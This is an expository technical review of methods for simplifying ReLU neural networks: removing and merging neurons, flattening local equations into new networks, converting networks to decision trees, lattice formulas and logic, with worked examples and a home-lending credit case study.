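A merged list of equations still depends on the original network to assign each input to its group. The alternative is to change the network itself so that it has fewer pieces. Exact changes make a network smaller but usually leave the number of pieces the same. In one set of trained networks, approximate changes removed about a sixth of the regions. The largest reduction came from turning local equations into the neurons of a new network with one hidden layer, which is called flattening, and then deleting most of those neurons. On a home-lending dataset, a flattened network with two neurons kept almost all of the original network's AUC.

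### Removing neurons without changing the function

*Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam, 2019) describes an algorithm that shrinks a network without changing its output on a chosen set of inputs. For each neuron, the algorithm uses mixed-integer programming to find the largest and smallest pre-activation z on that set. If z is never positive, the neuron always outputs zero, so the algorithm deletes it. If z is never negative, the neuron is always on and outputs z. Such a neuron is redundant if its weights are a linear combination of the weights of other always-on neurons in the same layer.

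In Knauth's toy network, for example, take the inputs with x₁ between 2 and 4 and x₂ between 6 and 8. All three first-layer neurons are on throughout this box, and the weights of neuron 3 are a combination of the other two:

(1, 0) = 0.2 · (3, 2) − 0.4 · (−1, 1)

If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three neurons' outputs, including the biases gives

h₃ = 0.2h₁ − 0.4h₂ − 1.8.

Neuron 4 in the next layer computes 2h₁ + h₂ − 5h₃ − 2. Substituting for h₃ turns this into h₁ + 3h₂ + 7. The same substitution works for neuron 5, so neuron 3 can be removed.

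The two remaining first-layer neurons are also always on, which makes the whole layer a single linear step. The algorithm therefore removes the layer and connects the inputs directly to neurons 4 and 5:

output = ReLU(5x₂ + 6) − 4 · ReLU(7x₂ − 11x₁ − 2) − 5

Two neurons now do the work of five, with the same output everywhere in the box.

Neurons that switch can also be joined, if the weights and bias of one are a positive multiple c of the other's. ReLU(cz) equals c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so if the two neurons have outgoing weights a and a′, then

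a · ReLU(z) + a′ · ReLU(cz) = (a + a′c) · ReLU(z).

One neuron with the outgoing weight a + a′c replaces both. For a negative multiple the rule is ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, which leaves a linear term behind. The four-region example from earlier contains such a pair, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. Between −1 and 3, a single always-on neuron can supply that x:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 1 − ReLU(x − 1) + 0.1 · ReLU(x − 2)

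This version has three neurons and three activation regions, one for each linear piece, where the old one had four neurons and four regions.

Exact changes rarely reduce the number of regions like this. A neuron that is always on or always off within the chosen set of inputs has no border there, so removing it leaves the regions unchanged. Two neurons with positively proportional weights share a border, which remains after one is removed. In the toy network, the change shortens the calculation but not the list of equations, because neuron 5 still divides the box into two regions.

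The number of removable neurons can still be large. Kumar and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 to 500 neurons each on MNIST digits, and at every width more than 40% of the hidden neurons were always off. But they had chosen to train with an L1 penalty and adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead the network), which produces many such neurons.

Limiting the inputs makes more neurons removable and reduces the number of regions. In a network with 20 hidden neurons, 458 activation patterns occurred over the full range of pixel values. When every pixel was confined to the darkest tenth of the range, 64 patterns remained. In the darkest thousandth, only one remained, so the network was linear there and needed no hidden layers.

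### Building a network from a list of pieces

One can also work in the other direction, starting with the regions and equations and constructing a network that reproduces them. Kumar and colleagues show how to do this with two hidden layers, however many layers the original has:

1. The first hidden layer computes the z that each original neuron would have under every combination of on/off states in the layers before it.
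2. The second hidden layer has a neuron for each combination of states up to the original's next-to-last hidden layer, or several if the network has several outputs. The neuron computes the output for that combination and subtracts a penalty, which is a large number H times the amount by which the input violates the combination's inequalities.
3. The output layer adds up the results. The correct combination has no penalty, and for the others the penalty normally makes ReLU return zero.

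(The construction assumes that outputs are never negative, because the original network also applies ReLU to its outputs.)

The method fails close to borders. In the toy network with H = 1,000, the input (2, 3.001) lies just across the border where neuron 2 turns on. The correct combination gives 16.005. The combination with neuron 2 off violates its inequality by only 0.001, so its penalty is 1 and it contributes 15.004 instead of zero. The total is about 31, nearly twice the right answer. A larger H narrows the strip of inputs with such errors but doesn't eliminate it, so Kumar and colleagues claim equality only at a chosen distance from the borders.

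The new network is also much bigger than the old one. For a network with 15 hidden neurons in three layers, the construction needs 15,690 neurons if it covers every conceivable pattern and 3,440 if it covers only those that occur. For 35 neurons in five layers, the figures are about 672 million and 3,940. Even without the impossible patterns, the size grows with the number of regions.

A different construction uses maxima and minima. For example, the tall tent from the first section is max(0, min(x, 2 − x)). A function with k pieces can always be written as the maximum of at most k minima, each over at most k equations. ReLU can compute a maximum because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (Chen, Garudadri and Rao, 2022) proves that the number of neurons needed grows at most quadratically with the number of pieces,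 regardless of the number of inputs, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially.

Even a quadratic bound doesn't help simplify a network with many pieces. The credit network has 160 hidden neurons and 7,423 occupied regions, and the square of 7,423 is about 55 million. Merging regions first would make the bound much smaller, but merged equations usually jump at their borders, and no ReLU network can reproduce a jump exactly. A network with fewer pieces therefore has to be a new approximation.

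### Moving and merging borders approximately

Plate and colleagues start from the trained weights and look for neurons that are nearly redundant. They run a large sample of inputs through the network, record each neuron's z and output, and then make three changes:

1. If a neuron is on for at most 10% of the sample, they lower its bias until it is off for the whole sample, then delete it.
2. If two neurons in the same layer have almost proportional outputs, apart from a constant, they merge them. The correlation between the outputs must be at least 0.99, and the two neurons' on/off states may differ for only a few percent of the sample.
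3. If a neuron is on for at least 90% of the sample, they raise its bias until it is always on.

They shift a bias only if the shift is at most 30% of the range of the neuron's z over the sample. After every change, they also adjust the next layer's biases to cancel the average error.

Changing a neuron's bias moves its border without rotating it, and a large enough change moves the border out of the sampled area. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x − 2.7) for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3, and its outgoing weight is 1. It is on for 7.5% of the inputs. Changing its bias from −2.7 to −3 turns it off for all of them and removes its kink from this range. This lowers the average output by about 0.011, so we add that amount to the next layer's bias to compensate. The average error is then zero, but the error is still 0.011 for most inputs and −0.289 at x = 3.

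Two neurons can be merged using a small regression that estimates one neuron's output from the other's. Suppose neuron B's output is approximately twice neuron A's plus 0.1, and the outgoing weights are 3 for A and 0.5 for B. Replacing B with 2A + 0.1 changes A's outgoing weight to 3 + 0.5 · 2 = 4 and adds 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 to the next bias. A's border then replaces B's.

Plate and colleagues illustrate the steps on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers and random weights. Turning off the nearly off neurons reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, merging reduced it to 65, and fixing the nearly on neurons reduced it to 44. The final network's outputs matched the original's with an R² of 0.998, which means that the squared differences between them add up to 0.2% of the variation in the original's outputs.

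The reduction was much smaller in trained networks. Plate and colleagues trained networks with five layers of 25 neurons on the "peaks" function, a standard test surface over two inputs with several hills and valleys. They compared their method with two common ways of shrinking a network. Pruning deleted the 20% of neurons with the smallest weights in each layer and then briefly retrained the rest. Distillation trained a new network of that smaller size from scratch to imitate the original. The averages over five networks were:

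| Network | Regions | R² on test data | Seconds to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | – |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 2.7 |
| Pruned | 5,154 | 0.8642 | 91.5 |
| Distilled | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 764.8 |

Region reduction removed 16% of the regions but increased the average absolute error from 0.023 to 0.101. Plate and colleagues attribute the drop in R² to individual networks for which the shared settings were too permissive. Distillation left fewer regions and a smaller error, 0.035. It took thirteen minutes, almost 300 times as long, but that is a short wait for someone studying one network carefully. Distillation was therefore the better method for interpretation in this test, although 4,321 regions would still be far too many to read.

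Plate and colleagues cared about speed because they wanted to use the networks inside optimization problems, where every neuron that can switch on or off adds a yes/no variable. Their largest problem, the one with three chemical processes from the previous section, was planning aviation fuel production. When the original networks were trained with an L1 penalty, region reduction cut computing time by about 40% for networks with one hidden layer and 50% for those with two.

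The solutions were close to the reference, but in two cases the problem had no solution after region reduction. Plate and colleagues think the likely cause is a network that predicts the shares of different hydrocarbons in a product. The shares must add up to one, and slight overestimates by the network can violate this constraint.

They didn't test whether the reduced networks were easier to interpret, and they counted regions only for the peaks function. They also warn that the method depends on the sample and may work less well with many inputs. A neuron that is off for every sampled applicant could still turn on for an unusual one, and if it had been deleted, the network's output would not reflect that difference.

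### Flattening: local equations become neurons

Knauth keeps the local equations and discards the regions. His flattening algorithm takes the equation of every occupied region, leaving out constant ones, and turns each equation w·x + b into a neuron ReLU(w·x + b). These neurons form one hidden layer. Only the output weights are trained, using logistic regression on the training labels.

Using a local equation as a neuron changes the function. The equation originally applied only in its own region, but the neuron affects the output wherever the equation is positive, including places where the original network used other equations.

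For instance, take the tall tent minus ½ as a classifier that predicts class 1 when the output is positive, which happens between 0.5 and 1.5. Its two sloping equations are x − 0.5 and 1.5 − x. A flattened network built from them could compute

101 − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.5) − 100 · ReLU(1.5 − x).

This equals 1 between 0.5 and 1.5 and is negative below 0.49 and above 1.51. The predicted classes barely change, but the peak at x = 1 disappears. The flattened network has kinks where the old equations equal zero, which are the class boundaries in a classifier, but none where the old pieces met. Knauth expects numerical targets to be harder because the new network must match slopes as well as the points where the output is zero.

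Knauth tested flattening on artificial data with two features and on MNIST images, where the networks had to tell even digits from odd ones. For each dataset, he trained 25 networks in each of 12 shapes. Changes in average accuracy were statistically significant at the 5% level in 15 of the 24 comparisons, with 10 improvements and five losses, all five in networks with at most ten hidden neurons. On MNIST, flattening raised the accuracy of networks with five layers of 20 neurons from 97.5% to 97.8%.

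Flattened networks can have many more neurons than the originals, which may account for some of these gains. Knauth notes that a linear model can separate data more easily in more dimensions, and each added neuron adds a dimension. The tests had no control with the same number of random neurons, so they don't show how much the local equations contributed.

### Shrinking the flattened network

A flattened network becomes simpler only when neurons are deleted. Knauth removes the neuron with the smallest output weight, refits the output layer with logistic regression, and repeats. The regression uses an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small by penalizing the sum of their squares.

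Deleting a neuron merges the regions on either side of its border. If the neuron's output weight is small, the two regions' equations are nearly equal, and refitting replaces them with something like their average. Knauth recommends removing one neuron at a time, because many neurons that each add a small bend in the same direction can form a broad curve, and removing them all at once would straighten it.

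The size of a neuron's output weight isn't a fully reliable guide to its importance, because rescaling the neuron's weights can shrink the output weight without changing the function. Multiplying the output weight by the length of the neuron's input weight vector would avoid this problem.

Knauth applied the whole procedure to home-lending data from the bank Wells Fargo, with 55 features. Only about 1% of the loans had defaulted, so he sampled equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults. The original network had three layers of ten neurons and 202 occupied regions, and flattening gave it 201 neurons. These are the test results at five sizes:

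| Hidden neurons | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (original) | 75.3% | 0.8470 |
| 201 (flattened) | 76.6% | 0.8463 |
| 17 | 76.8% | 0.8458 |
| 3 | 76.0% | 0.8432 |
| 2 | 75.9% | 0.8426 |

The two-neuron network's AUC was only 0.0044 lower than the original's, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Knauth picked the size of 17 because it had the highest test accuracy, so that accuracy is probably a little optimistic.

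The original network had 202 occupied regions, the three-neuron network had four, and the two-neuron network had two. One of those two regions contained most of the loans. The other contained loans with high credit scores, low loan-to-value ratios and no missed payments, and the network predicted that none of them would default. With only one neuron, that region's output became constant and accuracy fell.

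This is the strongest result for rebuilding a network with fewer pieces, but it comes from one dataset and one original network. Knauth doesn't report a logistic regression fitted directly to the 55 features. Since one equation covers most of the loans, such a regression might perform nearly as well as the two-neuron network without any flattening.

### Flattening after merging

Sudjianto and colleagues merge the local equations into groups before flattening, as in the previous section, and build the hidden layer from the groups' equations. The new network needs no lookup table or copy of the original network, and its output has no jumps.

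They compared the flattened networks with networks of equal size that started from random weights. The table shows average results on test data, where "error" again means the mean squared error:

| Dataset | Measure | Flattened | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | error | 0.0839 | 0.3351 |
| Circles | AUC | 0.8845 | 0.8280 |
| Boston housing | error | 0.0087 | 0.0132 |
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.7962 | 0.7545 |

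Flattening did better than starting from random weights on all four datasets. The reason is clearest for the wave. Always predicting the wave's average value would give an error of about 0.47, so the randomly started networks had learned little of its shape. A hidden layer of ten neurons can produce 11 straight pieces, which is enough for a good fit, so these networks were evidently large enough and failed because training didn't find suitable weights. The larger original network had already found useful slopes and positions for the pieces, and flattening carried them over to the smaller one.

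The comparison therefore shows that local equations are a better starting point than random weights, but not that flattening finds the best small network. A harder test would compare flattening with the best of many random starts for each small network, or with distilling the original into a network of the same small size.

Flattening was also slightly less accurate than using the merged equations directly, except on the circles data. On the credit data, ReLU may explain part of the loss. Merging often left a single equation there. If that equation becomes a single neuron, the network gives the same score to every applicant for whom the equation is negative, so it can't rank those applicants. Logistic regression with the same equation would still rank them.

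### How training changes the number of regions

The number of regions also depends on how the original network was trained. Kumar and colleagues found fewer regions in MNIST networks trained with an L1 penalty, and fewest when they added adversarial examples. A network with 30 hidden neurons trained with only the penalty had 1,696 activation patterns, while one with 35 neurons trained with both had 354. They attribute the drop to weights that become zero, which leaves more neurons always on or always off. But some of their small networks failed to learn under adversarial training, so accuracy needs checking as well as the number of regions.

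On the peaks function, however, Plate and colleagues found that networks trained with an L1 penalty had 8,560 regions on average, 27% more than those trained without it. The two groups were about equally accurate. The penalty may have been too weak to remove neurons. Shrinking a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor doesn't move its border, so smaller weights alone don't mean fewer regions. In Zhao and colleagues' review classifier, stronger penalties did reduce the number of equations.

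The L1 penalty cut the optimizer's average solution time on the peaks networks from 147 seconds to 10, even though the networks had more regions and therefore a longer list of equations. Smaller weights give the optimizer tighter limits on each neuron's z, which speeds up its search.

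## Can the pieces be written as a decision tree or as logical rules?

Every ReLU network can be written as a decision tree, with the neurons' on/off conditions as its tests and a local equation at each leaf. The tree computes the same function as the network, so accuracy doesn't change. But it can be enormous, and its tests are hard to read because each one usually mixes all the features. Deleting branches that no input can reach and joining leaves with equal equations both make the tree smaller. Researchers have also turned the pieces into logical formulas, which are better suited to automatic checking than to human reading.

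### Turning a small network into a tree

A decision tree starts with a yes/no test, and each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the prediction. In the most familiar kind, every test compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether income is above $50,000. In a tree built from a ReLU network, each test is whether a neuron's z is positive. Trees that test weighted sums of several features are called oblique, because their boundaries can run at an angle to the feature axes.

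Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and three hidden neurons:

- Neuron 1, in the first layer, has z = x₁ + x₂.
- Neuron 2, also in the first layer, has z = x₁ − x₂.
- Neuron 3, in the second layer, has z = h₁ − h₂ + 1, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of neurons 1 and 2.

The network's output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 1), the output of neuron 3. The tree tests neuron 1, then neuron 2, then neuron 3. The last test takes a different form on each branch, because neuron 3's z depends on which of the earlier neurons are on:

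| Neuron 1 on? (x₁ + x₂ > 0) | Neuron 2 on? (x₁ − x₂ > 0) | Test for neuron 3 | Output if yes | Output if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 > 0 | 1 | unreachable |
| no | yes | x₂ − x₁ + 1 > 0 | x₂ − x₁ + 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | x₁ + x₂ + 1 > 0 | x₁ + x₂ + 1 | unreachable |
| yes | yes | 2x₂ + 1 > 0 | 2x₂ + 1 | 0 |

For example, the input (3, 1) turns on neurons 1 and 2, which leads to the last row. There 2x₂ + 1 is 3, so neuron 3 is on and the output is 3.

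Three neurons give 2³ = 8 leaves, but inputs can reach only six of them. In the first row, neuron 3's z is always 1, so the neuron can't be off. In the third row, the test for neuron 1 has already shown that x₁ + x₂ is positive, so x₁ + x₂ + 1 must be positive too. Deleting the two unreachable leaves makes two tests unnecessary, so the tree ends up with five tests and six leaves, one leaf for each activation region.

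Two of the six leaves output 0, and their regions share a border. Joining them reduces the number of equations to five. It also shortens the description, because the joined region needs only two conditions, x₂ ≤ −0.5 and x₂ ≤ x₁ − 1, while each path in the table has three. This works because the joined region is convex, which many merged regions are not.

### What a tree can show about a trained network

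Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives an algorithm for this conversion and applies it to small trained networks. One has a single input and four hidden neurons, and Aytekin trained it to compute x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. It uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero. Each neuron still has two states, so the full tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves. Many are unreachable. For instance, once x is below −1.16, there is no need to test whether it is also below 0.32. After the deletions, five leaves remain:

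| Range of x | Equation |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

The list makes the network's mistakes easy to find. Aytekin points out that the borders aren't symmetric around zero, although x² is, and that the outer pieces continue in a straight line, so they lose accuracy far from zero. At x = 5 the network gives about 14.5 instead of 25. The equations also show that the output is negative near zero and that the slope drops from 2.37 to 0.55 at x = 0.32, whereas the slope of x² always rises. But with only one input, a graph of the output would show all of this.

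The tree is much harder to follow when the network has two inputs. Aytekin trained another network with four hidden neurons to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Its tree has 15 tests even after the deletions, and each test is a weighted sum of both coordinates. The tree needs less computation than the network because an input goes through only about four tests on average, but it has 39 parameters, compared with the network's 15.

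### Deleting and joining branches as a form of merging

Joining leaves with the same equation is exact merging. Deleting unreachable branches doesn't merge any pieces, because those branches contain no inputs. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses both steps. Its method removes every test whose answer follows from earlier answers and joins parts of the tree that compute the same function. These parts can be whole subtrees, so joining them can save tests as well as equations.

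The joined leaves don't have to be adjacent in the tree. In the three-neuron example, the two leaves with output 0 are in different halves of the tree, because neuron 1 is off for one and on for the other. Once they are joined, two branches lead to the same leaf, so the result is a directed graph instead of a tree.

The simplified graph isn't unique, because it depends on the order of the tests. In trained networks there is also usually little to join, since different regions almost never have exactly equal equations unless a whole layer is off. (In the example, neuron 3 is a whole layer.)

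The graph can also be used to compare two models exactly. Schlüter and colleagues subtract one model's graph from the other's to get a new graph whose leaves give the difference between the outputs. This graph shows where the models differ, if anywhere, and by how much. The method works for functions with jumps, so it could measure a merged model's fidelity on every possible input, not just a sample. But the computation grows with the product of the two graphs' sizes, and a graph can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

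An equivalent tree also inherits any unnecessary complexity from the network. Schlüter and colleagues give the example of |x − y|, which has only two linear pieces. Two neurons can compute it exactly, because |x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x). But when they trained networks to approximate its four corner values, they needed a much larger network, and substantially smaller ones failed to get close.

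A more drastic way to shrink the tree is to delete every branch that no training example reaches. Aytekin suggests this for applications that can treat inputs on the deleted branches as invalid. The remaining branches correspond to the occupied regions, so the credit network's tree would probably reject many new applicants as invalid inputs.

### Why an equivalent tree can be unreadable

Before unreachable branches are deleted, the depth of the tree equals the number of hidden neurons, so each extra neuron doubles the number of leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 neurons gives 2⁶⁴ branches. With two inputs, most of these branches are unreachable, because 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 parts. With dozens of inputs, deletion helps much less.

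A path in the credit network's decision tree can have up to 160 tests of 36 numbers each, or 5,760 numbers in total. That is nearly as many as the whole network has weights and biases. Even a perfectly balanced tree would need at least 13 tests on some path to give each of the 7,423 occupied regions its own leaf.

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent tree with a local equation at each leaf. They argue that computing the tree lets people fully understand the network's behaviour, but acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. Schlüter and colleagues similarly say their graphs are as accessible as decision trees. But decision trees are considered readable because they are usually small and test one feature at a time. Proving that a network is equivalent to a tree doesn't make the tree readable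 if it has thousands of leaves and 35 features in every test.

### Training a network to be a small tree

The tree's size is easier to control if researchers choose it before training. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) do this in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* with "locally constant networks". In these networks, each activation region has a constant output instead of a local equation, just as each leaf of an ordinary decision tree has a constant output.

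In the version they train, each layer has one neuron, which receives the input features and the outputs of all earlier neurons. A network with M neurons is then equivalent to an oblique tree of depth M with up to 2ᴹ leaves. With 12 neurons, the tree has 4,095 tests, all computed from the weights of those 12 neurons. The network therefore can't represent every tree of that depth, but sharing weights helps prevent overfitting.

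Lee and Jaakkola compute the output from the slopes of the neurons, which are constant within a region, so the output is constant there too. A constant output gives the usual training methods no direction in which to adjust the tests. Lee and Jaakkola therefore begin training with a smooth version of ReLU and gradually replace it with ReLU itself, so the finished model is exactly a tree.

They tested the method on predicting properties of molecules. The first four rows below give the AUC, and the last gives the root-mean-squared error, for which lower is better. "Local equations" refers to a ReLU network that keeps a linear equation in each region, and a random forest averages the predictions of many ordinary trees:

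| Dataset | Locally constant network | Best other single tree | Local equations | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bace | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.818 | 0.869 |
| HIV | 0.728 | 0.636 | 0.737 | 0.796 |
| SIDER | 0.624 | 0.577 | 0.677 | 0.685 |
| Tox21 | 0.781 | 0.676 | 0.813 | 0.839 |
| PDBbind | 1.508 | 1.530 | 1.627 | 1.256 |

The locally constant networks beat the other single trees of the time on all five datasets, but random forests did even better. Keeping the local equations instead of using constants improved the AUC on three datasets.

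Few of the possible leaves contained data. On Bace, which has 1,513 molecules, the training examples reached only 86 of the 4,096 leaves in a tree of depth 12. About 8% of the test molecules fell in leaves that no training example had reached.

These trees are still hard to read because each test can use every feature of a molecule, and each molecule has 2,048 yes/no features in the four datasets measured by AUC. When Lee and Jaakkola drew a 16-leaf tree for the HIV data, they showed only the largest weights in each test.

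### Rules for each region

Each path through a tree can also be written as an "if–then" rule. In the three-neuron example, one rule is that if x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then the output is x₁ + x₂ + 1. Villani and McBurney treat each inequality as a statement that is true or false, and describe an activation region by joining such statements with "and". Merging regions that have the same equation joins their conditions with "or". These rules contain the same information as the tree, so they are shorter only if some conditions or regions can be removed.

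*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses fewer conditions by considering only the neurons on certain connected paths through the network. It explains different paths separately, such as one that supports the predicted class and one that opposes it, instead of giving one equation for the complete output.

### When local equations give exact SHAP values

To measure a feature's effect, SHAP replaces some features with background values, such as their averages, and records how the output changes. Villani and McBurney show that if the original input and all these altered versions lie in one activation region, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its actual and background values.

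In the three-neuron example, the input (3, 1), the background (2, 0), and the mixed points (3, 0) and (2, 1) all lie in the region with the equation 2x₂ + 1. So x₁ gets a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ gets 2 · (1 − 0) = 2. These sum to the rise in output from 1 at the background to 3 at the input.

With the background (0, 2), the combinations lie in two different regions. The outputs are:

| | x₂ = 2 | x₂ = 1 |
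|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 3 | 2 |
| x₁ = 3 | 5 | 3 |

Changing x₁ from 0 to 3 raises the output by 2 in one column and by 1 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.5. The value for x₂ is −1.5. The simple formula would wrongly give 0 and −2.

Villani and McBurney expect most altered inputs to land in other regions. Their general formula handles this by using the right equation for each combination of features, but the number of combinations doubles with every added feature, reaching about 34 billion per applicant for the credit data's 35 features. Unwrapping doesn't reduce that number, and running the network on the same combinations would give the same outputs.

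A later paper, *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (2023), claims that the list of local equations gives exact SHAP values almost instantly. The simple formula can't give exact values in general, as the background (0, 2) shows.

### Combining the pieces with maxima and minima

Like the tent in the previous section, any network's function can also be written as a maximum of minima, without any tests. For the three-neuron network, the output is always

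max(0, min(1, x₂ − x₁ + 1), min(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 2x₂ + 1)).

At (3, 1), the two minima are −1 and 3, so the output is 3, as before. Mathematicians call this a lattice representation.

*Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2025) translates networks into this form and then into logic. The networks take inputs between 0 and 1 and limit their output to the same range. The algorithm finds the regions and their equations layer by layer, using linear programs to skip impossible activation patterns, much like the searches described earlier. At the output, it also divides each region according to whether the output, before it is limited, is below 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1.

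For each region, the lattice formula takes the minimum of all the equations that are at least as high as the region's own equation throughout that region. This minimum equals the network's output inside the region. The maximum of these minima equals the network's output everywhere, provided that no minimum rises above the output in another region.

A condition called the lattice property guarantees this. For any two regions A and B, there must be an equation that is never above A's equation in A and never below B's equation in B. B's minimum then includes that equation, which keeps the minimum from exceeding the network's output in A.

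Preto and Finger show an example with five regions where the property fails. The line on which two of the equations are equal cuts through both of the regions where those equations apply. Splitting one of these regions along the line fixes the problem, so this translation sometimes needs more regions, which is the opposite of merging.

### From maxima and minima to logic

The last step uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement's truth value can be any number from 0 to 1. "Not a" has the value 1 − a, and one form of "a or b" has the value a + b, capped at 1. These two operations are enough to build maxima and minima. Fractions need extra variables. For example, requiring Z to have the same truth value as "not Z" forces Z to be ½.

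If the lattice property holds, the translation from regions to logic takes polynomial time. Preto and Finger mention verifying safety-critical systems, such as aircraft collision alerts, as a use for these representations. The logical formulas aren't short rules that a person could apply.

They tested the algorithm on 1,100 networks with random weights, one to ten hidden layers and up to ten neurons per layer. The lattice property held in all but one, a network with five layers of five neurons. That network had 91 regions, and 36 pairs of them violated the property. Because none of the networks was trained, it is unclear how often the property would hold in practice.

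The largest number of regions was 1,852, in a network with five layers of ten neurons. Networks with ten layers of five neurons, which also have 50 neurons in total, had at most 228. Part of the difference is probably due to the wider networks having twice as many inputs, since the number of inputs always equalled the layer width. Preto and Finger expect the number of regions to become a problem for larger, real-world networks and suggest looking for approximate representations with fewer regions.

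## Are the merged pieces easier for people to understand?

No published study seems to have tested whether people understand merged ReLU pieces more easily. A few equations are quicker to read than thousands, and in one home-lending case the merged equations agreed with what lenders expect. But experiments with much smaller linear models show that people often misjudge the size of a feature's effect, and that seeing the coefficients can make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Readers also need to know where each equation applies, which is hard to work out without the original network.

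### What a list of equations shows

The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a feature's effect. Its size can be compared with the other coefficients only if all features have the same scale, for example after dividing each one by its standard deviation. Suppose a lender has merged a network into three equations for the risk of default, with features scaled this way:

| Group | Applicants | Income | Late payments | Age |
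|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 150 | −0.4 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| C | 50 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Sudjianto and colleagues show all the equations together in a parallel coordinate plot. Each feature has a vertical axis, and each equation is a zigzag line that crosses each axis at the height of its coefficient for that feature. If most of a feature's coefficients are large and have the same sign, the feature is important and its effect has a consistent direction, as with late payments here. Large coefficients with different signs, as for age, mean the effect is curved or depends on other features. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, the feature could be removed from the model.

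To rank the features, Sudjianto and colleagues square each coefficient, multiply it by the number of training examples in the region and add up the results for each feature. Leaving out the constants, late payments account for 54% of the total in this example, age for 26% and income for 19%. Without the weighting by group size, age would come first. Even with it, age outranks income, although age has almost no effect for 80% of the applicants. Two thirds of age's total comes from the 50 people in group C, because squaring turns a coefficient of 2 into 4. Readers can see this difference between the groups in the separate equations but not in the ranking.

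A profile plot shows one feature in more detail by drawing each equation's line for that feature over the region's data, usually for the largest 10 or 30 regions. Sudjianto and colleagues shift every line so its average is zero, which makes slopes easy to compare but hides whether one group has higher scores than another. In the Boston housing data, the two most important features were the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. *Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (Sudjianto, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) uses parallel coordinate plots for networks with one wide hidden layer, and combines the local coefficients to find interactions between features.

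These plots can also mislead. Sudjianto and colleagues say that a feature has a consistently increasing effect if all its coefficients are positive, but their plots leave out regions with a single example or class. The plot for the FICO credit data therefore covers only about 130 of the 7,423 equations. Another problem is that merging creates jumps. In the four-region example, the merged function has slopes of 1 and 0.05, both positive, but its output drops at x = 1. A lender who wants to be sure that a higher income never raises the predicted risk must therefore check the borders between regions as well as the signs of the coefficients.

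### The home-lending case

Sudjianto and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a million home loans with 55 features, after altering the data for confidentiality. About 1% of the loans had defaulted. They used about a third of the loans for training and another third for testing, and balanced the data by keeping only as many non-defaults as defaults.

The network had two hidden layers of five neurons and 62 occupied regions, 14 of which contained a single loan or a single class. Merging left three groups, and each got its own logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Sudjianto and colleagues describe the groups as borrowers of middle, low and high credit quality:

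| | Middle | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loans | 5,602 | 747 | 219 |
| Share that defaulted | 46% | 90% | 15% |
| Main variables | credit score, loan-to-value ratio | delinquency status | loan made before or after the financial crisis |
| AUC within the group | 0.831 | 0.680 | 0.987 |
| AUC on all training loans | 0.854 | 0.584 | 0.736 |

In the middle group, the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home) mattered most. In the low-quality group, borrowers who were up to date with their payments were less likely to default. In the high-quality group, loans made after the crisis did better, which Sudjianto and colleagues attribute to stricter lending standards.

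The effect of time also differed between groups. A longer prediction horizon went with a lower risk of default for low-quality loans but a higher risk for high-quality ones. Sudjianto and colleagues say this fits credit theory. Such checks matter in a bank because the people who validate a model have to judge whether its effects make business sense.

Merging also shortened the list from 62 equations to three. Each equation has 55 coefficients and a constant, so the total fell from 3,472 numbers to 168. However, the network itself has only 316 weights and biases, and it is still needed to assign loans to groups.

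The default rates in the table are higher than in the original data because defaults make up half of the balanced sample but only about 1% of the original loans. Without the balancing, the rates would be roughly 0.9% for the middle group, 9% for the low-quality group and 0.2% for the high-quality group.

#### Did merging improve accuracy?

Sudjianto and colleagues report in their results table that merging raised the test AUC from 0.8316 to 0.8388, but in the text they give the original network a test AUC of 0.8429. If the text is right, merging lowered the AUC slightly.

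The gain also has no error bars and comes from one network and one split of the data. If the test set was about as large as the training set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.005, compared with a gain of 0.007. Testing both models on the same loans gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than of either AUC alone, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with another network.

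The lender also may not need three equations. When applied to all the training loans, the middle group's equation has an AUC of 0.854, slightly above the complete merged model's 0.8532, so it ranks those loans at least as well as all three equations together. In Knauth's two-neuron network for the bank's loans, one equation covered most of the loans, which suggests that a single equation may be enough there too.

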